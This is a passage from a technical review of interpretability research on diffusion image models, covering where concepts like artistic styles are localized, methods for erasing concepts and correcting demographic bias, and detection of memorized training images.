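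For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the numbering counts each layer's key and value matrices separately and the window has two positions, so "layer 8" is a single cross-attention layer, the fifth of 16. Five people compared 132 pairs of images with and without the changed input, and in 92.6% of their judgements they said the attribute had changed.

This result could be consistent with the earlier finding that cross-attention layers matter little, because the two methods test different things. Causal tracing tests whether one layer's normal output is enough to restore the style when the other layers receive a noisy prompt. LocoGen tests whether the style survives without one layer's contribution when the others receive the full prompt. Both results would follow if the fifth cross-attention layer is necessary for style but cannot produce it alone. Giving the artist's name only to that layer would test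 this explanation.

Another difference is that LocoGen can only locate where the prompt enters, because it changes only the text that cross-attention receives. In the example with three layers, it would always choose A. Basu and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as localized knowledge. To support this, they edited the key and value matrices of the selected layers with a formula like the one above. The edits removed styles and objects from the Stable Diffusion models, OpenJourney and SDXL, though they removed styles less completely in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Editing only the selected layers also worked better than editing all the layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 key and value neurons in the selected layers was enough to remove styles, but switching off 100 reduced image quality.

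In DeepFloyd, LocoGen finds layers where supplying a different prompt changes the picture, but edits to those layers fail. The researchers attribute this to the text encoder, T5, which lets every token read from every other. Tokens after the artist's name therefore also carry information about the style, but the edit changes only how the layer responds to the last token of the name. The location may be right, but style information can still reach the image through the other tokens.

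### Blocks of diffusion transformers

Trying every window is slow, and Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, replaced it with a score computed during normal generation. It measures how much a word writes to the image in each block. For word $j$ and image position $i$, the contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\left\lVert\sum_h a^{(h)}_{i,j}\,v_j^{(h)}W_O^{(h)}\right\rVert_2,$$

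where $a^{(h)}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$ and $v_j^{(h)}$ is the word's value vector. The program adds the heads before it takes the length, so two heads that write opposite vectors cancel out. It then averages over positions, prompts and seeds, and ranks the blocks.

To test the ranking, the researchers gave the top $K$ blocks a neutral prompt and the other blocks the original prompt. For example, the top blocks received "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert". They tested the styles of 1,108 artists and smaller sets of characters, celebrities, places, animals and unsafe content. They used a vision-language model to judge whether the content was still visible, and a separate measure of style similarity for the artists.

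In SANA, the highest-scoring blocks were mostly the same few across different kinds of content. In PixArt-α they were more scattered, though some blocks scored high for most kinds of content. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, famous places and celebrities depended on few blocks, and changing just two clearly lowered the CLIP score for characters. FLUX could still generate animals after changes to many more blocks.

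In PixArt-α, giving a neutral prompt to four of the 28 blocks removed the style of about 80% of the artists. Styles with flat colours and simple outlines, such as Patrick Caulfield's, took few blocks to remove, while Picasso's took six to eight and Van Gogh's about 12. Zarei and colleagues suggest that detailed, textured styles are spread across more blocks than abstract ones. Their evidence is thin, because it comes from showing GPT-4o the groups of artists and asking whether the grouping matched known characteristics of their styles.

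A concept may also seem spread out because the model needs less information to draw it. The model can probably draw an ordinary buffalo if any of the remaining blocks receives the word, whereas a recognizable Taylor Swift needs much more detail. In that case, the buffalo would still appear even if its name entered most strongly in two or three blocks.

Differences in how the models handle text vectors also complicate the comparison. In PixArt, using a neutral prompt in one block does not change the text vectors in the other blocks, but in FLUX each block receives its text vectors from the previous one. The researchers describe overwriting the text input of the selected blocks with vectors from a neutral run. Unless the program restores the original vectors afterwards, the neutral ones continue into later FLUX blocks, and a change to two blocks affects many more.

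The ranking works fairly well. For windows of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, an exhaustive search lowered style similarity by 0.081, while the six highest-scoring blocks lowered it by 0.070, and the search took 28 times as long as the ranking. A comparison with six random blocks would also be useful, because a block that writes long vectors tends to score higher regardless of the word.

Zarei and colleagues also fine-tuned only the highest-scoring blocks. Training nine of PixArt's 28 blocks on photographs of a particular dog gave better results than training all of them, and changed the model's images of other dogs less. This is useful in practice, but training any nine blocks might have the same effect, since training fewer weights generally changes a model less.

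### Weights that promote or suppress an object

A concept could also depend on a few weights in every layer. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimate the effect of setting each weight of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to zero. Let $J$ measure how strongly the model produces a concept. Testing every weight separately would take far too long, so they use a linear approximation:

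$$J(w)-J(\tilde w)\approx\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\tilde w$ are the weights after those in the set $S$ have become zero. If a weight is 0.2 and its gradient is 3, removing it should lower $J$ by about 0.6, so it promotes the concept. With a gradient of −3, removal should raise $J$ by the same amount, so the weight suppresses the concept. In 1,000 trials with random sets of weights, the predicted changes correlated well with the real ones.

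To remove an object, they define $J$ as the squared difference between the noise predictions with the object's name and with an empty prompt. To strengthen it, they use the negative of the ordinary training loss on five real photographs. In each case they delete about 0.1% of the weights. The table gives the percentage of images, out of 500 per class, that a classifier recognized as the object, and the classifier's accuracy on nine other objects.

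| Object | Original | Promoting weights deleted | Suppressing weights deleted | Others, original | Others, promoting deleted | Others, suppressing deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2 | 0.4 | 27.6 | 86.1 | 80.1 | 82.4 |
| Chain saw | 69.0 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 76.3 |
| Church | 76.2 | 1.6 | 93.8 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| Gas pump | 79.0 | 0.2 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 67.7 | 77.3 |
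| Tench | 80.4 | 0.2 | 93.4 | 77.9 | 72.7 | 77.6 |

The effects on the chosen objects are much larger than those on the others, so the method finds weights that matter more for one object. It is less clear that the model has weights that specifically suppress churches. A weight that helps to draw barns might make churches slightly worse, and it would also get a negative score. Choosing weights by their effect on five photographs of churches is also a little like training on those photographs, except that weights can only be set to zero.

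Nguyen and colleagues present this as evidence that knowledge is localized, in contrast to the causal tracing study, which found it spread across the U-Net. The two findings are compatible, because "localized" here means only that few weights matter. The program picks those weights row by row from every linear layer, so they are scattered over the whole network. In an 860-million-parameter U-Net, 0.1% of the weights would still be 860,000. Deleting them probably doesn't remove all of the knowledge, since prompts built to attack the edited model brought back the parachute in about half of the attempts.

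### Details that the prompt leaves open

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* examines how a model determines a person's gender, age and race when the prompt is only "a photo of a person", whereas the methods above all trace a word in the prompt. The researchers generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, labelled them with a classifier, and trained linear probes to predict the label from each attention layer's activations, averaged over the image positions.

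Probes after self-attention were clearly better at predicting gender than probes after cross-attention, and both did best near the middle of the U-Net. The researchers then steered the model toward a more even mix of people by taking the direction that separates the two labels in a few of the best layers and adding it during generation. They also fine-tuned either the self-attention or the cross-attention layers. The table gives the distance between the actual and desired mix, so lower is better.

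| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

For gender, 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.085 to about 56 to 44. Steering after self-attention is much more effective for all three attributes. (The model rarely draws old people unprompted, so the researchers added prompts such as "a person with gray hair" when they located age.)

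The study concludes that self-attention determines gender in the generated images. Its reasoning is that the prompt doesn't mention gender, so the difference between two images must start in the noise. Self-attention then spreads early cues across the image and makes details in different places, such as hairstyle and lipstick, consistent with each other.

This is plausible, but the probes are weak evidence for it. For a fixed prompt, a cross-attention layer can only mix the same value vectors in different proportions, so its output is poorly suited to carrying information that varies between seeds. Self-attention outputs are computed from the image itself, so they would contain the person's gender regardless of which part of the model determined it. Convolutional layers also combine neighbouring positions, and running the same probes on them would show whether the result is specific to self-attention.

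The seed determines whether a single image of "a person" shows a man or a woman, possibly through self-attention. But the 90 to 10 split across many images may depend on associations that the text vectors bring in through cross-attention.

The researchers also claim that unprompted choices use a different mechanism from prompted ones. A probe could distinguish between pictures of men generated from "a photo of a person" and from "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy on new images, compared with 50% by chance. For dark hair, accuracy was 89%. But the two prompts give the network different text vectors, so some difference would exist even if the mechanism were the same. Steering directions learned from explicit prompts reduced the gender imbalance about as well as those learned from the general prompt (0.087 against 0.089), which suggests that the two cases have much in common.

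In the best comparison between layers, researchers used SDXL with the prompt "a photo of the USA president" and steered 100 images toward Barack Obama.

| Self-attention layers steered | Success | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the most accurate probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The probes help to choose good layers, but intervening on 20 random layers still succeeds half the time. Interventions can therefore work in much of the network.

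### From a working intervention to storage

Concluding that a layer stores a style because withholding the style's name from that layer removes the style requires five premises. Some of them have stronger evidence than others.

| Premise | Evidence from image models |
|---|---|
| The change removes the style without ruining the picture | Good for LocoGen's examples. Weaker for deleted weights, which also affect other objects |
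| The same change in other layers does less | Good for LocoGen, which tries every window, and for steering in SDXL |
| The layer also has this role when nobody intervenes | Fair for prompt swaps, which use ordinary text. Weak for noisy embeddings and strong steering |
| Its weights hold the style's appearance, and don't just pass on a code | No direct test |
| No other layer holds the same information | Doubtful, since steering works in many layers and attacks bring back deleted objects |

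The fourth premise is hard to test because nobody knows where the model stores a given concept. Zarei and colleagues list this lack of ground truth as a limitation, but their fine-tuning offers a way around it. When they train only nine blocks on a new dog, what distinguishes that dog must be in the changed weights of those blocks. One could teach the model a new dog by training nine blocks that score low for dogs, then compute the scores for the new dog's name. If the scoring method still picked the usual high-scoring blocks, it would be finding where the name enters rather than where the model stores the dog's appearance.

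In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give a strong reason not to treat a successful edit as proof of having found the right place, as researchers often do. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and edited different layers to make the model give a false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect for that fact is large.

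They found no such relationship. At the layer that editors normally use, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Across other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one can override what the others contribute. An edit to layer C in the example above would do the same.

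Hase and colleagues found that some layers are better to edit than others, but that tracing couldn't predict the best layer for a particular fact. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, edits work only in the layer that tracing identifies. This doesn't contradict their finding, because that layer is the same for every concept, so the encoder can't be used to test whether tracing predicts the best layer for a particular one.

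SDXL could be used to test whether the location of an edit matters, because LocoGen locates styles at position 45 and objects at position 15. If location matters, style edits should work better at 45 and object edits better at 15. Existing comparisons show that edits in the located layers work and that they beat edits to all layers, but they do not show that swapping the two locations would make the edits fail.

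Steering in SDXL partly answers the objection, since the probes predicted which layers would work better than random ones. Fine-tuning in Stable Diffusion 1.5 supports the objection, because probes performed better on self-attention but fine-tuning cross-attention did more to even out age and race. The best place to intervene therefore depends on the type of intervention, even for the same attribute in the same model.

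A concept's location may also depend on the prompt. In *DreamReader*, a toolkit for such experiments, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 pairs of prompts to train an intervention that adds spectacles to SDXL Turbo's images. For "a photo of Simba" it worked in the shrinking half of the U-Net, and for "a photo of Jack Sparrow" it worked best in the enlarging half. Two prompts are far too few to establish a pattern, but we would not expect this difference if spectacles had a fixed location.

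## Concept removal as a test of features and locations

If researchers know which features or weights produce a concept, they should be able to remove it, leave unrelated output intact, and predict what else will change. For example, if the features for "horse" also produce manes, removing them should damage pictures of lions but not of cars. Passing this test is harder than adding a horse to a picture, which many different interventions can do. Removal is also used to keep models from imitating an artist or producing explicit images, so researchers can compare their results with those of many ordinary fine-tuning methods.

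A concept can disappear from a model's images because the model no longer responds to prompts for it (suppression) or because the weights no longer encode what it looks like (deletion). *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) introduced similar terms, "guidance-based avoidance" and "destruction-based removal". Ordinary prompts can't distinguish suppression from deletion. A diffusion model draws a coherent picture even for a string of random letters, so if a prompt for a dog produces a picture without one, the model may be unable to draw dogs or may only have stopped responding to the word.

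### Blocking sparse features

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) removes concepts by changing SAE features during generation. It uses one SAE for styles and one for objects, trained on activations from all 50 denoising steps at two cross-attention blocks in the upsampling half of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A feature's score for a concept at a given step is its share of the total activation on examples with the concept minus its share on examples without it, which is nearly the same measure Surkov and colleagues used for RIEBench. Most features score about zero, as does any feature that is equally active on all examples, and the method selects only about two features per object.

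At each step, the program encodes the activations and changes a selected feature wherever it exceeds its overall average:

$$f_i\leftarrow\gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,f_i,\qquad\gamma_c<0.$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's activation and $\mu(i,t,D_c)$ is its average at step $t$ on examples with the concept. For styles, $\gamma_c$ is −1, so a feature that averages 2 on the concept and is now at 3 changes to −6. The program then decodes the result and adds back the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Cywiński and Deja call the edit ablation, but it reverses the features' signs instead of setting them to zero, so it doesn't show that the model needs them.

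The benchmark, UnlearnCanvas, has 50 styles and 20 objects, and comes with a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on them. Classifiers check whether the removed concept is gone and the others are still recognizable. ESD, EDiff and SalUn are fine-tuning methods, and SalUn changes only the weights it selects by their gradients. UCE edits the cross-attention weights directly. The table gives percentages, except for FID.

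| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 | 61.4 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 65.6 |
| EDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 182.0 |

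SAeUron has the best balance for styles, but SalUn does better on all three measures for objects. When SAeUron removed objects, almost a quarter of the images also lost their style, which suggests that the selected features did not stand only for objects. SalUn leaves the styles alone. The test conditions also favoured SAeUron on styles, because its SAEs were trained with 81,600 prompts that covered the benchmark's own styles and objects. Concepts absent from the SAE's training were harder to remove.

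SAeUron needs 2.8 GB of graphics memory, compared with 17.8 GB for ESD and 30.8 GB for SalUn, and one SAE can be used for many concepts. However, generation takes about 10% longer, and the strength and number of features have to be tuned separately for each object.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, investigated why objects are difficult to remove. Strong negative factors spread the activations over a much wider range than normal and cause severe artefacts in the pictures, while weak factors leave an object such as a horse in place. An unsupervised SAE may also split an object among many features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) avoids this by training with labels so that each concept gets one feature, but the artefacts appeared with those features too, so splitting does not fully explain the difficulty.

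Cassano and colleagues then used the features only to find the object. Wherever a horse feature exceeded its average, they replaced the whole activation vector with one from a randomly chosen position without a horse in the same picture. This method has no strength setting to tune, and it raised the average of the three object scores to as much as 95.3%, slightly above SalUn's 94.3%.

The method works because the features locate the horse well. But the replacement removes everything at those positions, including whatever the SAE missed, so it doesn't test whether the features capture all the information the model uses to draw a horse. The replacement vectors also come from a background that already has the requested style, which would help preserve the style.

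### Rewriting the response to a name

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes how the cross-attention layers respond to a concept's name. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each key and value matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2.$$

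$E$ is the list of concepts to edit and $P$ the list to preserve. To erase the painter Kelly McKernan's style, the target $v_i^*$ is the old output for "art". The second sum keeps the outputs for the preserved names the same. The solution is exact and takes less than a minute to compute:

$$W=\Bigl(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

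Suppose a text vector has two numbers and the old matrix, $(1,0)$, outputs the first of them. "Van Gogh" is $(1,0)$ and "Monet" is $(0.6,0.8)$, so their outputs are 1 and 0.6. To change Van Gogh's output to 0 and keep Monet's at 0.6, the new matrix must be $(0,0.75)$. The output for a third painter at $(0,1)$, who is on neither the erase list nor the preserve list, then rises from 0 to 0.75, even though this vector is at right angles to Van Gogh's. The formula predicts such side effects exactly for the keys and values, but it doesn't predict how they will affect the later layers.

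Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to remove ten kinds of object, one at a time, without specifying any concepts to preserve. A classifier's accuracy on the removed object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while its accuracy on the other nine rose to 79.8%. With ESD, accuracy was 12.6% on the removed object and 63.2% on the others. On UnlearnCanvas, however, UCE did more damage than any other method in the table. The two tests use different models and prompts, so the good result doesn't hold in every setting. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also concludes that direct edits of this kind vary in how well they isolate their target.

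Erasing 100 artists at once lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions only from 31.3 to 30.1, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1 and made FID five times worse. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate images well. A simpler explanation may be that the two lists always contained 1,000 artists in total, while the text vectors of Stable Diffusion 1.x have 768 numbers, so one matrix cannot in general satisfy 1,000 separate constraints.

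### Describing the target by its activations

UCE represents a concept by the text encoder's output for a few short prompts that name it. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that this representation misses prompts that evoke the concept without naming it. Cross-attention activations describe what the model is about to draw, which may be the same for many wordings, while text vectors describe the prompt.

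The later version of this work, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026), describes the method, now called CASE. The program runs six prompts for the target from ten noise samples each, for ten steps, and records every cross-attention layer's output, averaged over the image. Singular value decomposition gives the main directions of these outputs. The program does the same for concepts to keep. If $P_F$ projects onto the directions to forget and $P_R$ onto those to retain, it multiplies the layer's key and value matrices by

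$$M=I-P_F(I-P_R).$$

The operator leaves a vector within the retained directions unchanged, because $(I-P_R)$ sends that vector to zero. It completely removes a target direction at right angles to the retained ones, and only partly removes a target direction that overlaps with them. For example, if the target direction is $(1,0)$ and the retained direction is $(0.6,0.8)$, the operator turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.36,0)$, so 36% of the target remains.

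An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so editing the value matrix to remove chosen directions from those vectors also removes them from the head's output. This doesn't hold for the keys, which are used only to compute attention weights. Moon and colleagues do not report editing the key and value matrices separately.

To compare activations with text vectors as descriptions of a concept, researchers trained classifiers on each, using six prompts for the target concept and 54 for related concepts. They then tested the classifiers on more natural prompts for the target. The classifiers recognized 64% of these prompts from activations and 12% from text vectors, but the test didn't measure false alarms. A better comparison made the same edit with directions from each source. The target remained in 39% of images with text vectors and 14% with activations, while related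 concepts survived about equally well (61.3% and 60.6%).

The table compares CASE with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Target" is the share of images in which a detector still finds the removed concept, and "others" is the average detection rate for nine concepts of the same kind. AdaVD also projects activations, but does so during every run instead of changing the weights.

| Method | Styles, target | Styles, others | Characters, target | Characters, others | Celebrities, target | Celebrities, others |
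|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 0.636 | 0.855 | 0.663 | 0.685 | 0.621 |
| ESD | 0.103 | 0.408 | 0.014 | 0.310 | 0.078 | 0.467 |
| UCE | 0.372 | 0.140 | 0.011 | 0.482 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| AdaVD | 0.347 | 0.637 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.606 |
| CASE | 0.207 | 0.601 | 0.077 | 0.598 | 0.102 | 0.607 |

ESD removes more than CASE in every category but does far more damage. For characters, AdaVD does better than CASE on both measures. CASE has the best combined score because that score also includes image quality and resistance to prompts designed to bring the concept back, and AdaVD did poorly against those prompts. CASE adds nothing to generation time.

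CASE receives the nine "other" concepts as its list of concepts to retain, so the table shows that it can protect concepts the user names but doesn't show what happens to the rest. Without that list, removing Pikachu also removed much of the other characters. Moon and colleagues conclude that the edit then removes a broad direction instead of only the intended concept. The activations for Pikachu thus contain much that other cartoon characters share, and the list, rather than the target's own directions, makes the edit specific.

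### Changing the mix of people

Correcting bias is a related test. The aim is to remove the model's preference for, say, male engineers without removing men.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained an SAE on the U-Net bottleneck. They choose features by their effect on a small classifier $F$ that predicts gender, age or race from the features:

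$$S_i=(s_i-s_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(s'+\alpha(s-s'))}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $s$ is the set of feature activations and $s'$ is a set of baseline values. If a feature rises from 0 to 3 and each unit of increase adds 0.1 on average to the predicted probability of "male", its score is 0.3. The program adds up each feature's scores over generated images, then rescales or shifts the highest-scoring features during generation.

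The table shows how far the mix of people in Stable Diffusion's images was from an even one, so lower is better.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Direction in h-space (Latent Editing) | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| Learned direction (Latent Direction) | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| SAE features | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

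The SAE features worked very well for gender and age, but two other methods did better for race. One of them, steering after self-attention, started from the same values as the SAE features and did worse for gender and age. An even mix also depends partly on tuning, since the user sets the strength of the intervention. How well the intervention preserves the rest of the picture is better evidence about the features.

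Shi and colleagues separated the effects of their two components on a face model whose distance from gender balance was 0.226. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between images before and after the change.

| What changed | How they chose it | Distance from balance | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Most active | 0.190 | 0.806 |
| SAE features | Most active | 0.303 | 0.939 |
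| Neurons | Effect on the classifier | 0.072 | 0.860 |
| SAE features | Effect on the classifier | 0.002 | 0.948 |

Using SAE features preserved more of the picture, and choosing features by their effect corrected the balance. Choosing the most active features made the imbalance worse, which is further evidence that a feature's activity is a poor guide to what it does. The features chosen by effect included short hair, moustaches and faces seen from the side, and the side-view feature affected both age and gender. Correcting gender this way should therefore also change hairstyles and poses.

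Gandikota and colleagues report that evening out race alone can shift the balance of gender, because the proportion of men in Stable Diffusion's images varies by race. Men appeared in 48% of images of "a black person" and 96% of images of "a native american person".

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first looked for the layers of diffusion transformers that influence a person's gender or race in the image. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in that attribute, and copied one layer's update at the image positions from one run to the other during the early steps. This is a form of causal tracing, so a high-scoring layer may only pass on what earlier layers added. Four layers stood out in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues then trained a vector for each of these layers and added it during the early steps.

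On the fairness scale, 1 means an even mix and 0 means everyone belongs to one group. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3 on 100 occupations.

| Change | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Trained vectors, selected layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |
| Trained vectors, random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Plain difference between two runs | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.134 |

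Intervening on random layers achieved 65% to 72% of the improvement, and the resulting images matched the prompts better and had higher quality scores. A slightly stronger intervention on those layers might have closed the gap. The result supports the claim that some layers are better places to intervene, but not the claim that the bias depends on six layers. The plain difference, used without training, had almost no effect, so training the vectors matters more than choosing the layers.

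FairFlow compares well with simpler methods in practice. Adding instructions to the prompt gave a better gender score (0.648) but lowered the image quality score from 0.749 to 0.484 and took 6 extra seconds per image. FairFlow lowered quality only to 0.739 and took 0.056 seconds.

### When a removed concept returns

Models can often still generate concepts that have been removed. Lu and colleagues tested seven removal methods on ten objects and three styles, and almost all of them looked successful with ordinary prompts. In closer tests, UCE and the two versions of ESD still showed clear traces of the removed concepts, and some methods that passed one test failed another. The three methods that best resisted searches for a way to bring a concept back also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A classifier recognized unrelated concepts in only 52% to 60% of the images made after using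 these methods, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four.

If a concept returns after an edit, the edited part was not the only place that held it. This is expected for UCE, which changes only the layers where a name enters the U-Net.

The reverse inference is weaker. Cywiński and Deja found that attempts to bring concepts back hardly affected SAeUron, and they suggest that competing methods mostly mask concepts instead of unlearning them. But SAeUron changes no weights, so the model can still generate the removed concepts without the SAE. SAeUron probably resists such attempts because it acts on the image activations, regardless of the prompt's wording. Moon and colleagues more cautiously describe their scores as measures of relative suppression. Most evaluations also test the model right after the edit, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention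 to whether a removal lasts through later fine-tuning.

Thorough removal doesn't prove that an edit found the right place, since enough damage to a model will remove almost any concept. An edit would be good evidence for a location if it were small, lasted, and had side effects that were predicted in advance. UnlearnCanvas would allow such a test for sparse features. Before removing horses, researchers would measure how active the horse features are on each of the other 19 objects, and predict that images of the objects with the most activity will degrade most. If the damage followed that order, and removing random features of the same strength didn't produce it, the result would be evidence for the horse features that counting missing horses can't provide.

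## Internal signs that an image was memorized

A model has memorized an image if it keeps returning one particular photograph of a horse, rather than drawing many different horses as a model that has learned the concept does. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of memorization. In verbatim memorization, the output is nearly identical to a training image. In template memorization, it repeats most of a training image but varies some details, such as colours.

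*Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a famous photograph of an Afghan girl. Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to keep its image generator from imitating the photograph. A near-exact copy would be verbatim memorization. In an example of template memorization, Stable Diffusion 2 responds to many prompts beginning with "Shaw Floors" by repeating a room from its training data with a different floor.

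Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, distinguish both forms of memorization from knowledge of a celebrity or an artist's style. For example, a 64×64 picture that can vary in 64 independent ways is a template copy if all the variation is confined to one 8×8 patch, because the other 4,032 pixels are the same every time. If the variation instead affects the whole picture, for example through pose and lighting, no pixel is fixed. The distinction is less clear for famous pictures such as Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa*, one of Wen and colleagues' examples, because a user who names that print is asking for a copy.

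### Measuring a copy

SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) is a network that turns a picture into a vector. The SSCD score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of a generated image and a training image, so identical images score 1. The threshold for counting an image as a copy is a convention. Wen and colleagues use prompts whose images score above 0.7. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) uses 0.75, where about 90% of matches are reported to be real copies.

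SSCD compares whole pictures, so it can miss a template copy when the image varies outside the copied region. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled images by hand and tested SSCD with a threshold of 0.5. Its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 1.000 for copies of whole images and 0.940 for partial copies.

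### The 500 prompts

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues extracted training images from Stable Diffusion by generating many pictures per prompt and looking for prompts that gave nearly the same picture with every seed. That year, Webster published lists of such prompts, including 500 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. According to Kim and colleagues, Webster labeled 86 of these as reproducing the image they originally captioned, 30 as reproducing a different training image and 229 as reproducing a template. The other 155 are labeled "none", meaning that their images vary and copy nothing.

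Most studies still use Webster's list because it links each prompt to its training image, which is needed to confirm a copy. Searching billions of images for a match takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues, however, could retrieve only 436 of the list's 500 images. The list for Stable Diffusion 2 has 219 prompts, but about 85% of them begin with "Shaw Floors". Lian and colleagues were still testing their method on these two old models in 2026.

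### The gap between two predictions

Classifier-free guidance already computes the predicted noise with and without the prompt. Wen and colleagues measure the distance between the two predictions and average it over $T$ denoising steps:

$$d=\frac1T\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\rVert_2.$$

An ordinary prompt gives different pictures with different seeds, so if a prompt gives the same picture regardless of the seed, the text must be changing the model's predictions unusually strongly.

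They compared the 500 memorized prompts with 2,000 ordinary ones and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random memorized prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. With one image per prompt and only the first denoising step, the AUC was 0.960, and a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts also flagged 76% of memorized ones. With four images and ten steps, these figures rose to 0.998 and 98.2%. Comparing 32 finished images per prompt with each other gave only 0.940 and 53.0%. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) uses the same gap to find memorized prompts for chest X-rays.

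Template copies tend to have smaller gaps than exact ones, since only part of the picture is fixed.

### Attention that stays on the prompt

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the start marker gets more than 80% of the cross-attention on ordinary prompts, and its share grows toward the end of the run. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, found that for memorized prompts, much of this attention goes to particular "trigger" tokens instead. These can be words, the end marker or padding. To measure the difference, they use the entropy of the average attention $\bar a_i$ on each token:

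$$E_t=-\sum_i\bar a_i\log\bar a_i.$$

Late in the run, attention has higher entropy for memorized prompts than for ordinary ones. Attention for memorized prompts concentrates on trigger tokens, but attention for ordinary prompts concentrates even more strongly on the start marker. For example, suppose a prompt has three tokens. If the start marker gets 0.90 of the attention and the other two tokens get 0.05 each, as in an ordinary prompt, the entropy is 0.39. If the start marker gets 0.3, a trigger token gets 0.6 and the remaining token gets 0.1, as in a memorized prompt, the entropy is 0.90.

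A detector based on the last fifth of the denoising steps reached an AUC of 0.9998 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.978 on version 2.0. Ren and colleagues also tested whether copying depends on the tokens that receive the most attention. When they hid the 60% of tokens with the least attention, memorized images hardly changed, while ordinary ones changed much more. Hiding the end marker and padding while strengthening the start marker lowered the average similarity to the training images from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3.

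Chen and colleagues look only at the end marker's attention map in the final denoising step. It is normally almost dark, but in memorized images it is bright where the picture copies a training image. They call this a "bright ending" and use the map $m$, with $N$ entries, to weight the prediction gap:

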